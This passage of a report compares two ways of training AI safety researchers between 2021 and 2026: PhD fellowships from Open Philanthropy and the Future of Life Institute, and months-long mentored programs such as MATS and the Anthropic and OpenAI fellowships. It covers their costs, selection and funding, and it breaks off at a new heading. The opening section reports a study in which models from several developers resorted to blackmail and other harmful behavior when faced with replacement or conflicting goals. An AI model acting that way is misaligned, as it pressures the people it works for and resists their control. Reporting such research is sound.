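# From PhD Fellowships to Months-Long Research Programs: AI Safety Training under Short Timelines, 2021–2026

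## What are the two ways of training an AI safety researcher?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems, especially future, more capable ones, from causing serious harm. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, divides technical work into empirical research, in which people run experiments on existing models, and theoretical research, in which they reason mathematically about systems that nobody has built yet. Researchers work in AI companies, universities and independent nonprofits. In one empirical project, trainees at the AI company Anthropic placed 16 leading models in simulated companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. They found that models from several developers resorted to blackmail and other harmful behavior when they faced replacement or a conflict over goals.

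Around 2021, the main philanthropic funders of AI safety trained newcomers through PhD fellowships, which pay a doctoral student's tuition, stipend and research costs, usually for up to five years. By 2026, much of the visible growth was in mentored research programs, where a newcomer works full time or nearly so on a project under an experienced researcher for roughly three to six months. Participants in both are called "fellows", which causes some confusion unless the word is qualified.

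### Timelines and research leads

The usual argument for the shorter format starts from AI timelines, which Forethought's *Broad Timelines* defines as the time until AI has truly transformative effects on the world. Since nobody knows the date, it makes sense to treat a person's timelines as a probability distribution over when AI of a stated level, such as AI able to automate AI research, will exist. Someone has short timelines if they put substantial probability on such AI arriving within a few years. The level needs to be stated because, as Forethought points out, people use "artificial general intelligence", "transformative AI" and "superintelligence" in different senses, so two forecasters who name the same year may have different events in mind.

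A reader commenting on Gleave, Ortega and McGowan's *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* pointed out a second mistake, which is to hear "probably within ten years" as "in about ten years". Suppose someone thinks transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and that its chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't already, is constant. That person gives it about a 7% chance of arriving in the first year and about a 29% chance within the first five, the length of a PhD fellowship.

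The post mostly gives the opinions of Adam Gleave, who did a PhD himself. He uses "research lead" for someone who generates and filters research ideas, decides how to respond to results, and directs others. A research contributor carries out a project that somebody else has set, for instance as an engineer on a company's safety team. Gleave thinks it typically takes around five years to become a lead. Much of the later dispute depends on this estimate, though it comes from one experienced person who is arguing for the PhD.

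### A PhD fellowship, year by year

Someone seeking a PhD fellowship applies to universities for a place and separately to a funder for money. 80,000 Hours says that admission to a top-20 machine learning program probably requires a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference, so successful applicants often already have research experience.

Bergal (2021), in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, invited current and incoming doctoral students to apply for a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a large funder. Open Philanthropy looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge and an interest in good outcomes from transformative AI, according to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020). Fellows received $40,000 a year to live on, $10,000 a year for research expenses, and their tuition and fees. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical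 PhD Fellowships* lists similar terms: five years of tuition and fees, $40,000 a year in the US, UK and Canada, and a $10,000 research fund. The institute, a nonprofit, took no applications in fall 2026.

Funders differ in how much they restrict what fellows study. Open Philanthropy let its fellows work on any topic within AI and gave them a broad mandate to think through which research mattered most. The Future of Life Institute funds only research on existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and excludes work that merely makes AI systems more competent. It also asks its PhD fellows to promise to give half their pay to charity if they join a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI within two years of finishing. The Cooperative AI Foundation asked applicants in 2024 for a two-page research proposal and two references, and it renews its grant each year only if the student is still working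 on cooperative AI.

After that, the university sets the schedule. Stanford, where two of the Future of Life Institute's PhD fellows enrolled, is one American example. Stanford University's *First-Year Research Rotation Program* lets first-year students spend a quarter in each of three research groups and requires them to choose a permanent advisor by the middle of the spring quarter. Stanford University's *Doctor of Philosophy in Computer Science* calls for students to meet three course requirements by the spring of the second year and file for doctoral candidacy by the end of that year. The breadth courses range from cryptography to human-computer interaction, and students need at least a B+ in a course for it to count.

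In the third year, students take a qualifying examination in the area of their planned dissertation. They may take it twice, and a second failure is grounds for dismissal. In the fourth year, they present a thesis proposal to a reading committee (the advisor and at least two others) and finish their teaching duties. They then complete the dissertation and take an oral examination. Under Stanford University's *Progress Guidelines*, the department asks the advisor once a year whether the student is on track.

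Students start research before they finish their coursework. At Stanford, they enroll in research units every quarter from the start, and they publish papers along the way. Gleave says an advisor helps mainly by giving faster feedback, since testing an idea can take six months, while an experienced mentor can often tell within a meeting whether it is promising. He adds that a student with a hands-off advisor can work on nearly anything for three to five years, long enough to try two or more risky agendas.

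British doctorates are shorter. The University of Oxford's *Key milestones for DPhil students* gives the expected time from admission to thesis as three or four years. In the university's *DPhil in Computer Science* timetable, students apply in the fourth term to transfer from probationary to full doctoral status, apply in the ninth for confirmation of that status, and submit the thesis in the twelfth, at the end of the fourth year. At the transfer stage, assessors look for a convincing research proposal and satisfactory progress on it.

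In the United States, a five-year fellowship that starts with the doctoral program runs out before the median computer science student finishes. The median 2024 graduate took 5.7 years from the start of the program, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, and Stanford lists its program at six years. Both Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute allowed for extra funding.

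### A mentored research program, month by month

MATS, the largest independent mentored research program in AI safety, began in the winter of 2021–22. For years the initials stood for ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, but MATS's *Frequently asked questions* expands them as Machine Alignment Transparency and Security. A cohort starts in January 2027.

Applications opened on August 18, 2026 and closed on September 6. Applicants first choose one or more tracks, which are broad areas such as empirical research, theory, policy or biosecurity. Those who pass this stage apply to streams within a track. A stream is a research agenda led by one or more mentors, who largely decide how its applicants are tested. MATS mentions coding tests, work tests, interviews and reference checks. Streams and applicants then rank each other, and a matching process uses both sets of rankings to produce a single offer,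 which is sent in November. MATS compares the procedure to applying to PhD supervisors. The comparison is only partly fair, because Stanford's students get most of a year to try out advisors, while a MATS fellow has a mentor from the first day.

One mentor, Neel Nanda, uses a trial period. For his summer 2026 stream, MATS (2025) advertised a five-week online exploration phase for about 32 people, about eight of whom would continue to the 12 weeks in person.

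The main program runs for 12 weeks at 40 hours a week, mostly in Berkeley or London. In the first month the fellow settles in and works out a project with the mentor, often by rethinking the idea they arrived with. Mentors vary in how directive they are and whether they care about low-level technical detail. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between, so the minimum is about 12 hours of meetings over the program. (Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour every other week.) A research manager on MATS's staff also meets most fellows weekly, helps with stalled projects and tracks deadlines. Midway through, the fellow hands in a research plan. In the third month they finish what they can and present it at a symposium, recently as a poster.

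Twelve weeks is little time for a paper, so MATS offers an extension phase in which fellows continue their research with funding. It lasts six or twelve months and begins about two weeks after the main program, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, an outline for the preceding cohort. Fellows need their mentor's endorsement, and reviewers score their milestones double-blind. About 80% of those who apply are accepted, and MATS estimated that roughly 75% of all fellows continue. The typical MATS fellow therefore spends roughly nine to fifteen months there. By MATS's weighting, about 60% of the time fellows spend in the program is extension time.

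Anthropic runs its own four-month program on a somewhat different plan. Mentors, all Anthropic researchers, pitch project ideas that fit the company's research priorities, and fellows choose among these ideas and then shape the project. They aim to produce a public output, such as a paper. Applicants don't need a PhD or earlier publications.

### The two formats side by side

| | PhD fellowship | Mentored research program |
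|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to 5 years of funding; the median US computer science doctorate takes 5.7 years | 12 weeks at MATS, then 6–12 months more for most; 4 months at Anthropic |
| Who selects | The university for the place, the funder for the money | At MATS, streams and applicants rank each other |
| Who supervises | A faculty advisor, later joined by a reading committee | A mentor, at least one hour a week at MATS, and a research manager |
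| Living costs | $40,000 a year | $1,600 a week at MATS, plus housing, travel and weekday meals |
| Access to models and compute | $10,000 a year from Open Philanthropy for all research costs, plus what the advisor's group has | $8,000 a month at MATS (autumn 2026); about $15,000 a month at Anthropic |
| Expected output | Papers and a dissertation | A research plan and a presentation at MATS; a public output such as a paper at Anthropic |
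| Credential | A doctorate | No degree |

The widest gap in the table is in compute, the processing power needed to train and run models. An Anthropic fellow's compute budget for one month is larger than an Open Philanthropy PhD fellow's allowance was for a whole year of travel, equipment and computing combined. Some of that gap reflects timing, because the Open Philanthropy terms date from 2020 and 2021 and experiments on large models have become more central since then. MATS's compute budget also rose quickly, from $12,000 for the full 12 weeks in summer 2026 to $8,000 a month that autumn. PhD students can also use university machines and their advisors' grants, which the fellowship notices don't include.

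A PhD matters for some careers and not for others. 80,000 Hours says that professors definitely need one and that the vast majority of research leads have one. MATS discourages people from applying if they mainly want an academic credential or a line on a resume.

A researcher can do both, entering a mentored program before, during or after a PhD. MATS looks for technical experience "generally at a postgraduate level", and its summer program runs between June and August, when doctoral students can more easily get away. Although Gleave advocates the PhD, he advises students whose departments have little interest in safety to spend time at a safety nonprofit or on a company's safety team, because a PhD by default does little to teach them whether a result matters for safety. He also thinks a year or two as a research contributor can be a good start for someone who plans to do a PhD later.

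The boundary has blurred further since August 2026, when MATS announced a Residency of six to 24 months for up to 30 experienced researchers a year. One track is for recent PhDs who want an alternative to a conventional postdoc. Another offers a two-year staff position to capable researchers who would prefer it to a PhD. This second track begins to resemble a doctorate because researchers have two years to develop an independent agenda, though it has no courses, committee or degree.

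So a tally of people in each format will count some of them twice, and a comparison of results has to account for the same overlap. Three questions follow. How far did emphasis move from PhD fellowships to mentored programs between 2021 and 2026? Does the argument from short timelines justify the move, whether or not it was what persuaded the funders? How good are the researchers who come out of the months-long programs, compared with those who spent five or six years on a PhD?

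## What happened to the PhD fellowships?

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, announced its last class of PhD fellows in April 2022, and the Future of Life Institute has stopped taking applications for its own fellowship. Neither has said that PhDs take too long. Coefficient Giving still pays for some graduate study through a general career grant program, and the Cooperative AI Foundation named its first PhD fellows in 2025.

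### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

Open Philanthropy's grants database lists five classes of the Open Phil AI Fellowship, one each spring from 2018 to 2022. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants, publishes its own figures. The two sources differ on the cost of the 2018 class and on the size and cost of the 2021 class.

| Class | Fellows | Total over five years | Cost per fellow | Applicants |
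|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1.245M (Open Philanthropy) or $1.135M (Good Ventures) | $178,000 or $162,000 | Over 180 |
| 2019 | 8 | $2.325M | $291,000 | Over 175 |
| 2020 | 10 | $2.3M | $230,000 | Over 380 |
| 2021 | 4 (Open Philanthropy) or 5 (Good Ventures) | $1.0M or $1.3M | $250,000 or $260,000 | 397 |
| 2022 | 11 | $1.84M | $167,000 | Not given |

The totals are estimates, because Open Philanthropy couldn't know future tuition or exchange rates. Its announcement of the 2021 fellows refers to four but profiles five people, so five is probably the right number. According to Good Ventures' figures, the program supported 41 people for about $8.9 million, or roughly $217,000 each.

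That is less than the cost of a full PhD, since the annual $40,000 stipend and $10,000 research allowance come to $250,000 over five years, before tuition. The average is probably lower because most fellows joined partway through a doctorate, and the money ran only to the end of their fifth year, according to GradFund, a Rutgers University service that helps graduate students find funding. Adam Gleave, who argues for the PhD in the post discussed earlier, was already in his fifth year when he joined the class of 2022.

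The 2022 figure is also low because the Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five of that year's eleven fellows. If the $1.84 million is only Open Philanthropy's share, it covered the equivalent of eight and a half fellowships at about $216,000 each, close to the program's average. Five full years on these terms would cost a funder $250,000 plus tuition, so the table's cost per fellow is a poor guide to the price of a PhD.

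The program didn't run out of applicants. Applications roughly doubled between 2019 and 2020, and in 2021 about 80 people applied for each place.

The end of the fellowship probably reduced AI safety training less than it might seem, though. Only six of the 41 fellows were incoming students when Open Philanthropy announced their awards. It described the other 35 as already doing a PhD, and most of them would presumably have finished with other funding. The fellowship may still have changed what they worked on, since students with their own funding depend less on an advisor's grants.

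Many fellows also worked on something other than safety. Catherine Olsson, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI program, wrote in a forum discussion that its AI fellows were mostly not early-career AI safety researchers. The fellows' profiles support this. Noam Brown, in the 2018 class, had built an AI that beat top human players at poker, and Aidan Gomez, in the 2019 class, was looking for ways to scale neural networks toward trillions of parameters. Others worked on topics closer to safety, such as Dan Hendrycks in the 2020 class, who was designing tasks to measure how well a model's behavior matches human values. Five members of the last class also held a Future of Life Institute fellowship that is only for research on existential safety, so that class was probably the most focused on safety.

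The fellowship had no classes after 2022. Bergal's call for applications, which closed on October 29, 2021, seems to have been the last. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have announced that it was ending the fellowship or explained why.

Open Philanthropy did announce the end of other programs. At the top of *Technology Policy Fellowship*, it states that the program no longer runs and directs readers to its career grants. In *The Century Fellowship*, it explained why it had closed a two-year program for people early in their careers, which was worth at least $100,000 a year. Applications closed in September 2023. Open Philanthropy had decided that shorter grants, or grants for a particular activity, were nearly always better, so running a separate program was a poor use of staff time.

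This explanation only partly fits the AI Fellowship. A five-year PhD grant is long, but it pays for a specific activity, which the Century Fellowship did not. Open Philanthropy also said that it based its decision mainly on considerations specific to that program, and it didn't mention AI timelines. The explanation shows that the funder had begun to favor shorter grants by 2023, but not why the PhD classes had stopped a year earlier.

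### The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship

The Future of Life Institute's fellowship for technical PhD students, named after the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, shrank before it ended. The institute lists eight fellows in the class of 2022, three in 2023, and two each in 2024 and 2025.

Applications for the 2026 class closed on November 21, 2025, but the Future of Life Institute lists no technical PhD fellows for that year. Its *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships* program, which had the same deadline, has two fellows for 2026, after three in 2025. Either the institute chose no technical fellows for 2026 or it hasn't added them to the list.

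Part of the drop after 2022 may be due to Open Philanthropy's departure. The institute and Open Philanthropy split the costs of five of the eight fellows in 2022. If the institute paid for the other three in full, it funded the equivalent of five and a half fellowships that year. The next year, without Open Philanthropy, it took three fellows.

The Future of Life Institute's Buterin fellowship was stricter about financial need than Open Philanthropy's, which welcomed students who already had funding and simply liked the community. The institute accepted students already in a PhD only if they would otherwise have had no funding for existential safety research. It also refunded short-listed applicants' application fees for up to five PhD programs, which helps people who haven't started yet. Each Buterin fellowship was therefore more likely to change what its recipient did, although there were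 only 15.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Fellowships*, the same notice of a pause in fall 2026 applies to the governance PhD fellowship and a postdoctoral fellowship. The institute praises its past fellows and says it is taking time to reflect on the program and reassess its direction. It says it has no date for reopening to share.

The institute did not keep its postdoctoral fellowship either, which suggests that the length of a PhD was not its main worry. The evidence is weak because an organization rethinking its grants may stop all of them at once for convenience.

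Buterin fellows promise that if they join a company the institute objects to within two years, they will give half their gross pay, including bonuses and stock options, to a charity that they and the institute agree on. The institute objects to any company that is racing to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence and is not pushing for strong, binding regulation, and it names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It considers a move from the fellowship to such a company a net negative for humanity, even if the fellow joins a safety team, and fellows must confirm that they know it holds this view.

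The institute says it wants a research community free from financial conflicts of interest. A researcher who owns stock in an AI company, or expects to, has a reason to judge that company leniently.

The condition applies to half of a fellow's gross pay, which is more than half of take-home pay unless tax relief on the donation makes up the difference, and it gives no date on which the donations end. A fellow can avoid it by working at a university or nonprofit for two years first. But some of the best-known safety teams are at the listed companies, so a student who wants to join one straight after a PhD has a good reason to look for other funding. By contrast, fellows in Anthropic's own four-month program have mentors who work at one of the listed companies.

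It's hard to say whether the condition discouraged people from applying. The institute's list of fellows doesn't include application numbers, and it is unclear which classes had to agree to the condition.

### PhD funding still open in 2026

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity, funds research on how groups of AI systems, or of AI systems and people, can avoid conflict when their goals differ. *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* lists 16 fellows chosen from 177 applications, and *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* lists 14 more chosen from 240. Applications for the next class are open until December 20, 2026.

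Adding this program to the other two changes the overall pattern considerably. The table shows the number of new fellows by class, excluding governance fellowships and individual career grants.

| Class | Open Philanthropy | Future of Life Institute (technical) | Cooperative AI Foundation | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | – | – | 5 |
| 2022 | 11 | 8 | – | 14 |
| 2023 | – | 3 | – | 3 |
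| 2024 | – | 2 | – | 2 |
| 2025 | – | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| 2026 | – | None listed | 14 | 14 |

The number of PhD fellows collapsed in 2023 and had recovered by 2025, but funding per fellow did not follow the same pattern. *Apply to the Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship by October 14th*, the call for the first class, offered up to $40,000 a year plus tuition. For the 2026 class, the Cooperative AI Foundation reserved living costs for exceptional candidates in the top 1% of applicants, which means two or three people out of 240. The foundation tops up their existing stipends for at most three years, so a student with $25,000 a year gets another $15,000.

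The other 2026 fellows receive annual budgets for conferences, computing, wellbeing and productivity, along with travel to events and access to the foundation's researchers. These benefits help someone who already has a funded PhD place, but they don't cover living costs. The short description in Cooperative AI Foundation's *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship* mentions similar budgets but no stipend. In 2026, the foundation awarded very few fellowships that paid a student's living costs, and perhaps none that covered tuition.

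Five of the 30 fellows in the foundation's two classes mention MATS, a mentored research program, in their biographies, and two of those five were still at MATS when the foundation announced their PhD fellowships. For these five, at least, the months-long program came before or alongside a doctorate and did not replace it.

Coefficient Giving still supports doctoral students, but less visibly, because there is no annual class. Its *Career development and transition funding* accepts applications at any time from people who want to work on global catastrophic risks, especially those from AI and biology. Graduate study is the first activity listed, and the first example of a suitable applicant is a final-year undergraduate who wants to do a master's or PhD in machine learning to contribute to AI safety research. Applicants submit a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, plus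 a budget, and usually hear back within about six weeks.

Coefficient Giving's career grants are meant for people who can't find enough money elsewhere, or whose existing funding comes with serious restrictions, such as heavy teaching duties or limits on what they may study. It may turn down a promising applicant who already has equivalent support. The old fellowship brought students together as a community, with gatherings once or twice a year for most of its classes, whereas a career grant supports one person's plan.

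It is unclear how many of the grants go to PhD students. Of the four past recipients whom Coefficient Giving profiles, one, Cecil Abungu, used a grant for a PhD at Cambridge on law and AI. Another used one for a master's degree, and the other two for a few months of study or career change. Coefficient Giving also lists nine examples of people it would like to support. Five describe projects of three to six months, such as a physicist teaching themselves machine learning, and two involve a degree. These examples don't show how the funding is divided, but they do show that a PhD is now one option among many in the program. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving began evaluating applications jointly with BlueDot Impact for several weeks, though Coefficient Giving still makes the final decisions. BlueDot Impact offers AI safety courses and its own career transition grants.

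Most AI safety PhDs probably never depended on these funders. Universities routinely pay computer science students through teaching and research posts, and governments and companies also offer fellowships. Annie Ulichney, a 2026 Cooperative AI fellow, has support from the US National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowships Program, and Lydia Liu, an earlier Open Phil fellow, also held a Microsoft fellowship. Grants like these don't require a student to work on AI safety, so a tally of safety fellowships won't include them. There doesn't seem to be a count of how many people were doing safety PhDs on such money in 2021 or in 2026, so the fall in dedicated fellowships doesn't show whether fewer people were training through doctorates.

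## How did months-long programs grow?

Short programs are easier to count than safety PhDs, because some of the largest publish figures on their participants. MATS has the longest record. It began under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and Open Philanthropy gave $195,000 toward the first cohort in November 2021. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program* describes it as a two-month program in which students would work under a mentor to research AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

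MATS had 60 fellows and 15 mentors in summer 2023, then 63 fellows and at least 20 mentors that winter. Ryan Kidd, its co-executive director, later said it had 100 fellows twice a year. He hoped to expand the summer and winter cohorts to 120 each in 2026 and add a third cohort in the autumn. MATS made about 120 offers for summer 2026, and the autumn cohort went ahead.

Applications to MATS grew faster than places. In winter 2023–24, 429 people applied and MATS accepted 15% of them. For summer 2026, MATS (2026) reports about 2,200 applicants and about 120 offers, an acceptance rate of about 5.5%, with another 63 people on a waiting list.

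The fall from 15% to 5.5% probably exaggerates how much harder it became to get in. In 2023, mentors generally set their applicants demanding questions and tasks, which put some people off. The 2026 count includes everyone who filled in a first form. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from early 2026, Kidd said that the previous cohort had accepted 4% or 5% of the people who completed the initial form, but 6.5% to 7% of those who went on to apply to particular mentors. (MATS sponsors the podcast, though the host said the interview wasn't part of that deal.)

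Between those two cohorts, places per cohort grew by about 30% a year and applications roughly doubled each year. Kidd's estimate of application growth is lower, at 40% to 70% a year. He contrasted it with an outside estimate that the AI safety field grows by about 25% a year. On either estimate of application growth, the number of people who want to enter the field is rising faster than the number working in it.

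### How MATS changed

MATS lowered its stipend after summer 2023 and later raised it again. Fellows that summer received $40 an hour. When MATS asked alumni for the lowest rate they would have accepted, the average was $13.50 an hour, and 35% said they would have come for nothing. For the next cohort, MATS and AI Safety Support, the nonprofit that paid the stipends, cut the rate to $30. The savings funded about 18 more people, well over a quarter of the cohort.

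MATS acknowledged that alumni are a biased group to ask about the stipend, since people who found it too low never joined. *Apply to MATS 8.0* (2025) offered $12,000 for a training phase and a two-month research phase in summer 2025. The current stipend of $1,600 for a 40-hour week is again $40 an hour, though inflation has made that worth less than in 2023.

Today's research manager role began as a coaching service at MATS. In summer 2023, five coaches helped fellows plan projects, work more productively and think about careers. MATS kept coaching separate from evaluation because a fellow might hide a problem from a mentor who helps decide whether they can continue. Fellows who used the service averaged 3.4 hours with a coach over the whole program, far less time than most fellows now spend in weekly meetings.

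MATS switched to research management the following winter. The median fellow estimated that it had saved them ten hours and let them accomplish 10% more. The ten hours saved wouldn't fully account for the 10%, since 10% of even an eight-week program is 32 hours, but a manager might also help by steering someone away from a bad project. The median mentor reported gaining four hours.

The extension phase has also become much more expensive. In 2023, many fellows applied to outside funders for money to continue after MATS, and the midway research plan was partly meant to make those applications easier to write. Fellows in the next cohort reported that funding had become more of an obstacle to their careers over the course of the program. Open Philanthropy later funded extensions. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2024) records $709,567 for up to ten mentors and scholars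 to continue their research. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* (2025) records a further $2.3 million the next spring for a single cohort's project extensions.

Applicant selection changed most recently. Mentors used to review their own applicants, and their standards varied so much that in winter 2023–24 one mentor accepted 2.6% of applicants and another 33%. MATS had begun paying for standardized coding tests, but could afford them for at most about a third of each mentor's applicants.

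MATS introduced a centralized review for its Summer 2026 cohort, and a language model did much of the grading. The model graded an initial screening exercise, then scored the remaining applications against rubrics. For empirical research, MATS combined these scores into a single number covering research skills, technical execution and soft skills. Roughly the top 600 applicants could then apply to particular streams, whose mentors ranked them as before, though Neel Nanda ran his own process in parallel. In most empirical streams, mentors therefore still choose their fellows, but from applicants a model has already scored highly.

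### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic first announced its fellows program as a small pilot for 10 to 15 people, with applications due in January 2025 and a six-month term starting in mid-March. Its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators over the previous year. The program was meant mainly for mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into AI safety, and Anthropic aimed for every fellow to be first or joint first author of a paper.

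The program soon became shorter and much larger. Fellows now stay for four months, with a possible extension, and several cohorts start each year. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, according to Anthropic, and the next cohort starts in January 2027. That total covers all cohorts so far, so it isn't directly comparable to the 10 to 15 people planned for the first one. It averages more than 100 people a year, at least half as many as MATS was taking in 2025.

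Anthropic also pays more. In a job advertisement for cohorts from July 2026, Anthropic offered $3,850 a week in the United States, £2,310 in Britain or C$4,300 in Canada. The American rate is 2.4 times what MATS pays, though MATS also provides housing. Fellows must already have the right to work in one of the three countries, because Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for them. Constellation, which runs an AI safety research center in Berkeley, handles the applications and hosts fellows there. Kidd thought Anthropic had accepted about 2% of applicants, but he was speaking from memory about another organization's program.

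OpenAI followed in April 2026, announcing a pilot fellowship of nearly five months, from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), fellows would receive a monthly stipend, compute and mentoring from OpenAI researchers, and would have to produce a substantial output such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. OpenAI valued research ability over academic credentials. The announcement did not include a cohort size.

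Fellows at both companies work largely with tools that outsiders can also use. OpenAI gives its fellows credits for its public models but no access to internal systems, and Anthropic expects its fellows to mainly use open-source models and public interfaces. The companies therefore mostly provide mentors and money, and a well-funded university group could run many of the same experiments.

OpenAI announced its fellowship hours after a *New Yorker* investigation reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. The Next Web presented the fellowship as a way to direct outside researchers toward safety questions without rebuilding the internal teams. The timing alone is weak evidence that OpenAI created the program in response to the article, since a paid fellowship probably takes more than a few hours to arrange. But adding outside fellows may not increase safety research overall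 if a company is also cutting its permanent staff.

### Smaller programs

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS is "far from the only program out there now" and named Pivotal, ERA, LASR Labs, SPAR and Astra among the alternatives. Constellation ran Astra in Berkeley alongside MATS in winter 2023–24 and, like MATS, paid $30 an hour. Astra later stopped, then restarted with help from former MATS staff.

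Kidd advises people to apply to these programs before or alongside MATS, since earlier research experience strengthens an application. Someone might therefore go through two or three of them, so adding up their cohorts would overstate the number of new researchers. BlueDot Impact's courses come even earlier, and Kidd recommends one to nearly everyone who applies to MATS. He believed that applications to BlueDot were growing by about 370% a year, but he didn't expect that rate to last.

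### Where the money came from

Open Philanthropy had a general call for "capacity building" projects, which bring people into AI safety or support those already in it. In September 2025, the call covered fellowships, internships, residencies, courses and bootcamps, among other things. Open Philanthropy gave MATS, BlueDot and ML4Good, which runs in-person AI safety bootcamps around the world, as examples of training programs it had funded. This call and a second program, for other global risks and effective altruism, replaced a 2021 call for outreach projects.

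Open Philanthropy said it was unlikely to provide general funding for an academic lab's research through the call, because the call was for training. It was open to funding a training or mentorship program hosted by an academic lab, and it had other programs for research. A new three-month fellowship fit the call easily, while a professor who wanted to pay for another doctoral student's research would probably have had to seek funding outside it.

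MATS received money from Open Philanthropy well before 2025, at first through other organizations. The table lists the grants that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures have published.

| Awarded | Paid to | Amount | Purpose | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $195,000 | First cohort | Good Ventures |
| Apr 2022 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $1,008,127 | Second cohort | Open Philanthropy |
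| Oct 2022 | Conjecture | $457,380 | MATS in London | Open Philanthropy |
| Nov 2022 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $2,047,268 | Third cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| Nov 2022 | AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 | Third cohort | Good Ventures |
| Apr 2023 | Conjecture | $245,000 | MATS generally | Open Philanthropy |
| Jun 2023 | AI Safety Support | $1,240,840 | Fourth cohort | Open Philanthropy |
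| Jun 2023 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $428,942 | Fourth cohort | Good Ventures |
| Nov 2023 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $2,641,368 | MATS generally | Good Ventures |
| Nov 2023 | AI Safety Support | $732,631 | Winter 2023–24 cohort | Good Ventures |
| May 2024 | AI Safety Support | $2,381,609 | Sixth and seventh cohorts | Good Ventures |
| Jun 2024 | MATS Research | $3,382,029 | Sixth and seventh cohorts | Good Ventures |
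| Oct 2024 | AI Safety Support | $709,567 | Extension phase | Good Ventures |
| Dec 2024 | MATS Research | $660,000 | Winter 2024–25 research expenses | Good Ventures |
| Mar 2025 | MATS Research | $2,321,550 | Winter 2024–25 extensions | Good Ventures |

These grants come to about $20 million, more than twice the $8.9 million that Open Philanthropy committed to all five classes of its AI PhD fellowship. They totaled $5.1 million in 2022, $5.3 million in 2023 and $7.1 million in 2024. Later grants may well have raised the total, since Kidd described MATS as well funded by Coefficient Giving while raising money for 2026.

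Open Philanthropy's funding for PhD fellowships and for MATS overlapped. It made its first grant to MATS while it was still choosing the last class of PhD fellows, and it paid for the second MATS cohort the month it announced that class. In 2022, before the PhD fellowship missed a year, it gave MATS nearly three times the $1.84 million it budgeted for that class.

Open Philanthropy listed its two 2024 awards for MATS's sixth and seventh cohorts under capacity building, but it listed its awards later that year for the extension phase and research expenses under a separate heading, risks from advanced AI. Some of the $20 million therefore paid for research as well as training, as a PhD fellowship does.

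MATS had funders besides Open Philanthropy. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks to humanity's long-term future, gave it $316,000 in June 2022 (Bergal, 2023, *April 2023*). The host of The Cognitive Revolution has supported MATS with small personal donations and as an advisor to another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

### What a place costs

A four-month Anthropic fellowship costs about $127,000 before benefits, office space and staff time. The stipend, at $3,850 a week, comes to about $66,700, and compute, at $15,000 a month, adds $60,000. The total is nearly 60% of Open Philanthropy's average PhD award ($217,000) and nearly 80% of the average in its cheapest class ($162,000).

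Much of the difference between these programs and a PhD is in monthly spending. Anthropic budgets nearly $32,000 a month for each fellow, more than seven times the amount under Open Philanthropy's standard terms for PhD fellows, which is about $4,200 a month before tuition.

Almost half of the $127,000 is for compute, and fellows may not use all of that compute. MATS fellows had to justify their compute spending, and Kidd said most spent far less than their limit. If Anthropic's fellows used half of their compute allowance, the total would fall to about $97,000.

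Anthropic funds its own fellowships, so philanthropists did not fund them in place of PhDs. MATS is a closer comparison for philanthropic funders. Kidd put the cost of each additional MATS fellow at $40,800, so one average PhD fellowship costs about as much as five more MATS fellows.

That figure probably understates the full cost of a fellow. It is the cost of adding one person to a program that already has staff and an office, and Kidd gave it without a breakdown in an appeal for donations. By January 2026, MATS had hosted 446 fellows. Open Philanthropy's $20 million in grants comes to about $45,000 per fellow, but the true average must be higher because other funders also contributed and the later fellows came after these grants.

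Extensions can cost more than the main program. The October 2024 grant comes to about $71,000 per person if it supported the full ten people. If that is typical, and if Kidd's $40,800 excludes extensions, funding a MATS fellow through both phases costs around $112,000. That is close to the cost of an Anthropic fellowship, but it covers roughly nine to fifteen months of training instead of four.

None of these figures includes the full cost of supervision. Universities pay most professors' salaries whether or not a particular student has a fellowship. MATS mentors give up time they could spend on their own research, and in winter 2023–24, 95% of them said that taking on another fellow would slow their projects. Anthropic's mentors are its own researchers, so the salaries it pays them while they mentor could be a large hidden cost.

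The cost of a place also differs from the cost of a trained researcher. If a funder wants people who can carry out projects set by others, five MATS places are good value compared with one PhD fellowship, provided most MATS fellows can do that work afterward. For a funder who wants research leads, the better value depends on how often each route produces one and how many of those people would have become leads anyway.

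## Do short timelines favour a short program over a PhD?

A PhD takes years as well as money. Someone who enrolls in autumn 2027 and takes five years will graduate in autumn 2032, and if AI systems do most AI research by then, the training may have come too late. People worried about this well before forecasts became as short as they are now. In *How should my timelines influence my career choice?*, a master's student in Amsterdam gave human-level AI about a 50% chance of arriving within 15 years. The student had planned on a PhD of four or five years but was considering engineering instead, because it seemed to need much less preparation.

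### The cost of a delay

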